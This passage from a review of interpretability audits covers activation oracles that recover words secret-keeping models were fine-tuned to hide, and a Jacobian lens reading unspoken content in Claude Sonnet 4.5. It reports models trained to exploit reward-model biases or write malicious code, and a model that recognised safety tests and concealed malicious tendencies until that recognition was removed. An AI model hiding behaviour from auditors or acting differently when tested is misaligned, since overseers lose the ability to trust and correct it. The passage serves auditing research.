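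Bersia and Gaintseva do not know exactly how the suppression works. One possible reason is that the hidden word leaves a trace in the activations throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question is. A constant signal does not help the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. Training the oracle on the original model instead of the suspicious one can avoid the problem, but someone who has downloaded only the finished weights may not have the original.

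An oracle's correct answers can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* explains that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. If a model has just given a hint about leaves, the oracle could recover the hint and guess the word, as any reader could. Bersia and Gaintseva tested for this by making the secret-keeping models produce neutral sentences such as "I understand." The oracle trained on the original model still did well on the models that normally give hints, so it was not relying only on the text.

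Its score of 94 per cent probably still overstates how well it would do in real audits. These models were fine-tuned only on examples about the secret, and Cywiński and colleagues had found that such training makes activations unusually easy to read. The oracle of Karvonen and colleagues scored 21 per cent on models trained mostly on unrelated conversation, though it was also reading a different model and answers to different prompts.

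### Reading words that a model does not print

The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is one of the more successful methods for reading content that a model represents but does not output. It improves on the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents words the way the final layer does. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model is likely to output, at that point or later.

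Suppose raising one internal value by 0.1 raises the score for the word "trick" by 0.3 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. The effect per unit is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, for an average of 2. The lens computes such averages for every value in a layer over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, which turns any activations from that layer into a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, a word ranks high if the activations generally make the model more likely to output it, even if the model doesn't output it this time.

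The lens showed content that was in neither the prompt nor the output. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. When the model read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had identified them as an attempt to insert instructions. The researchers also used the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one that had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored it in training, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

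The researchers also tested whether the models use this content, which a linear probe cannot show. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. A model can still write fluently when the researchers suppress everything the lens reads, but it does poorly at complex reasoning.

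These are the strongest results here for reading activations, because they concern a large commercial model and include tests of cause and effect. But words such as "secretly" and "trick" are much easier to interpret for someone who already knows what the model learned to do. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out from long lists of words at every layer and every position in the text, and the agent in *AuditBench* often failed to use clearer clues.

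A list without suspicious words also proves little. The lens has entries only for single tokens, although many concepts need several, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It detects only what the model is disposed to put into words, so it misses most of the features in the activations. The planned behaviour may therefore be absent, it may be in a part of the computation that the lens does not cover, or it may be computationally hidden, like the secret of an obfuscated circuit translated into weights.
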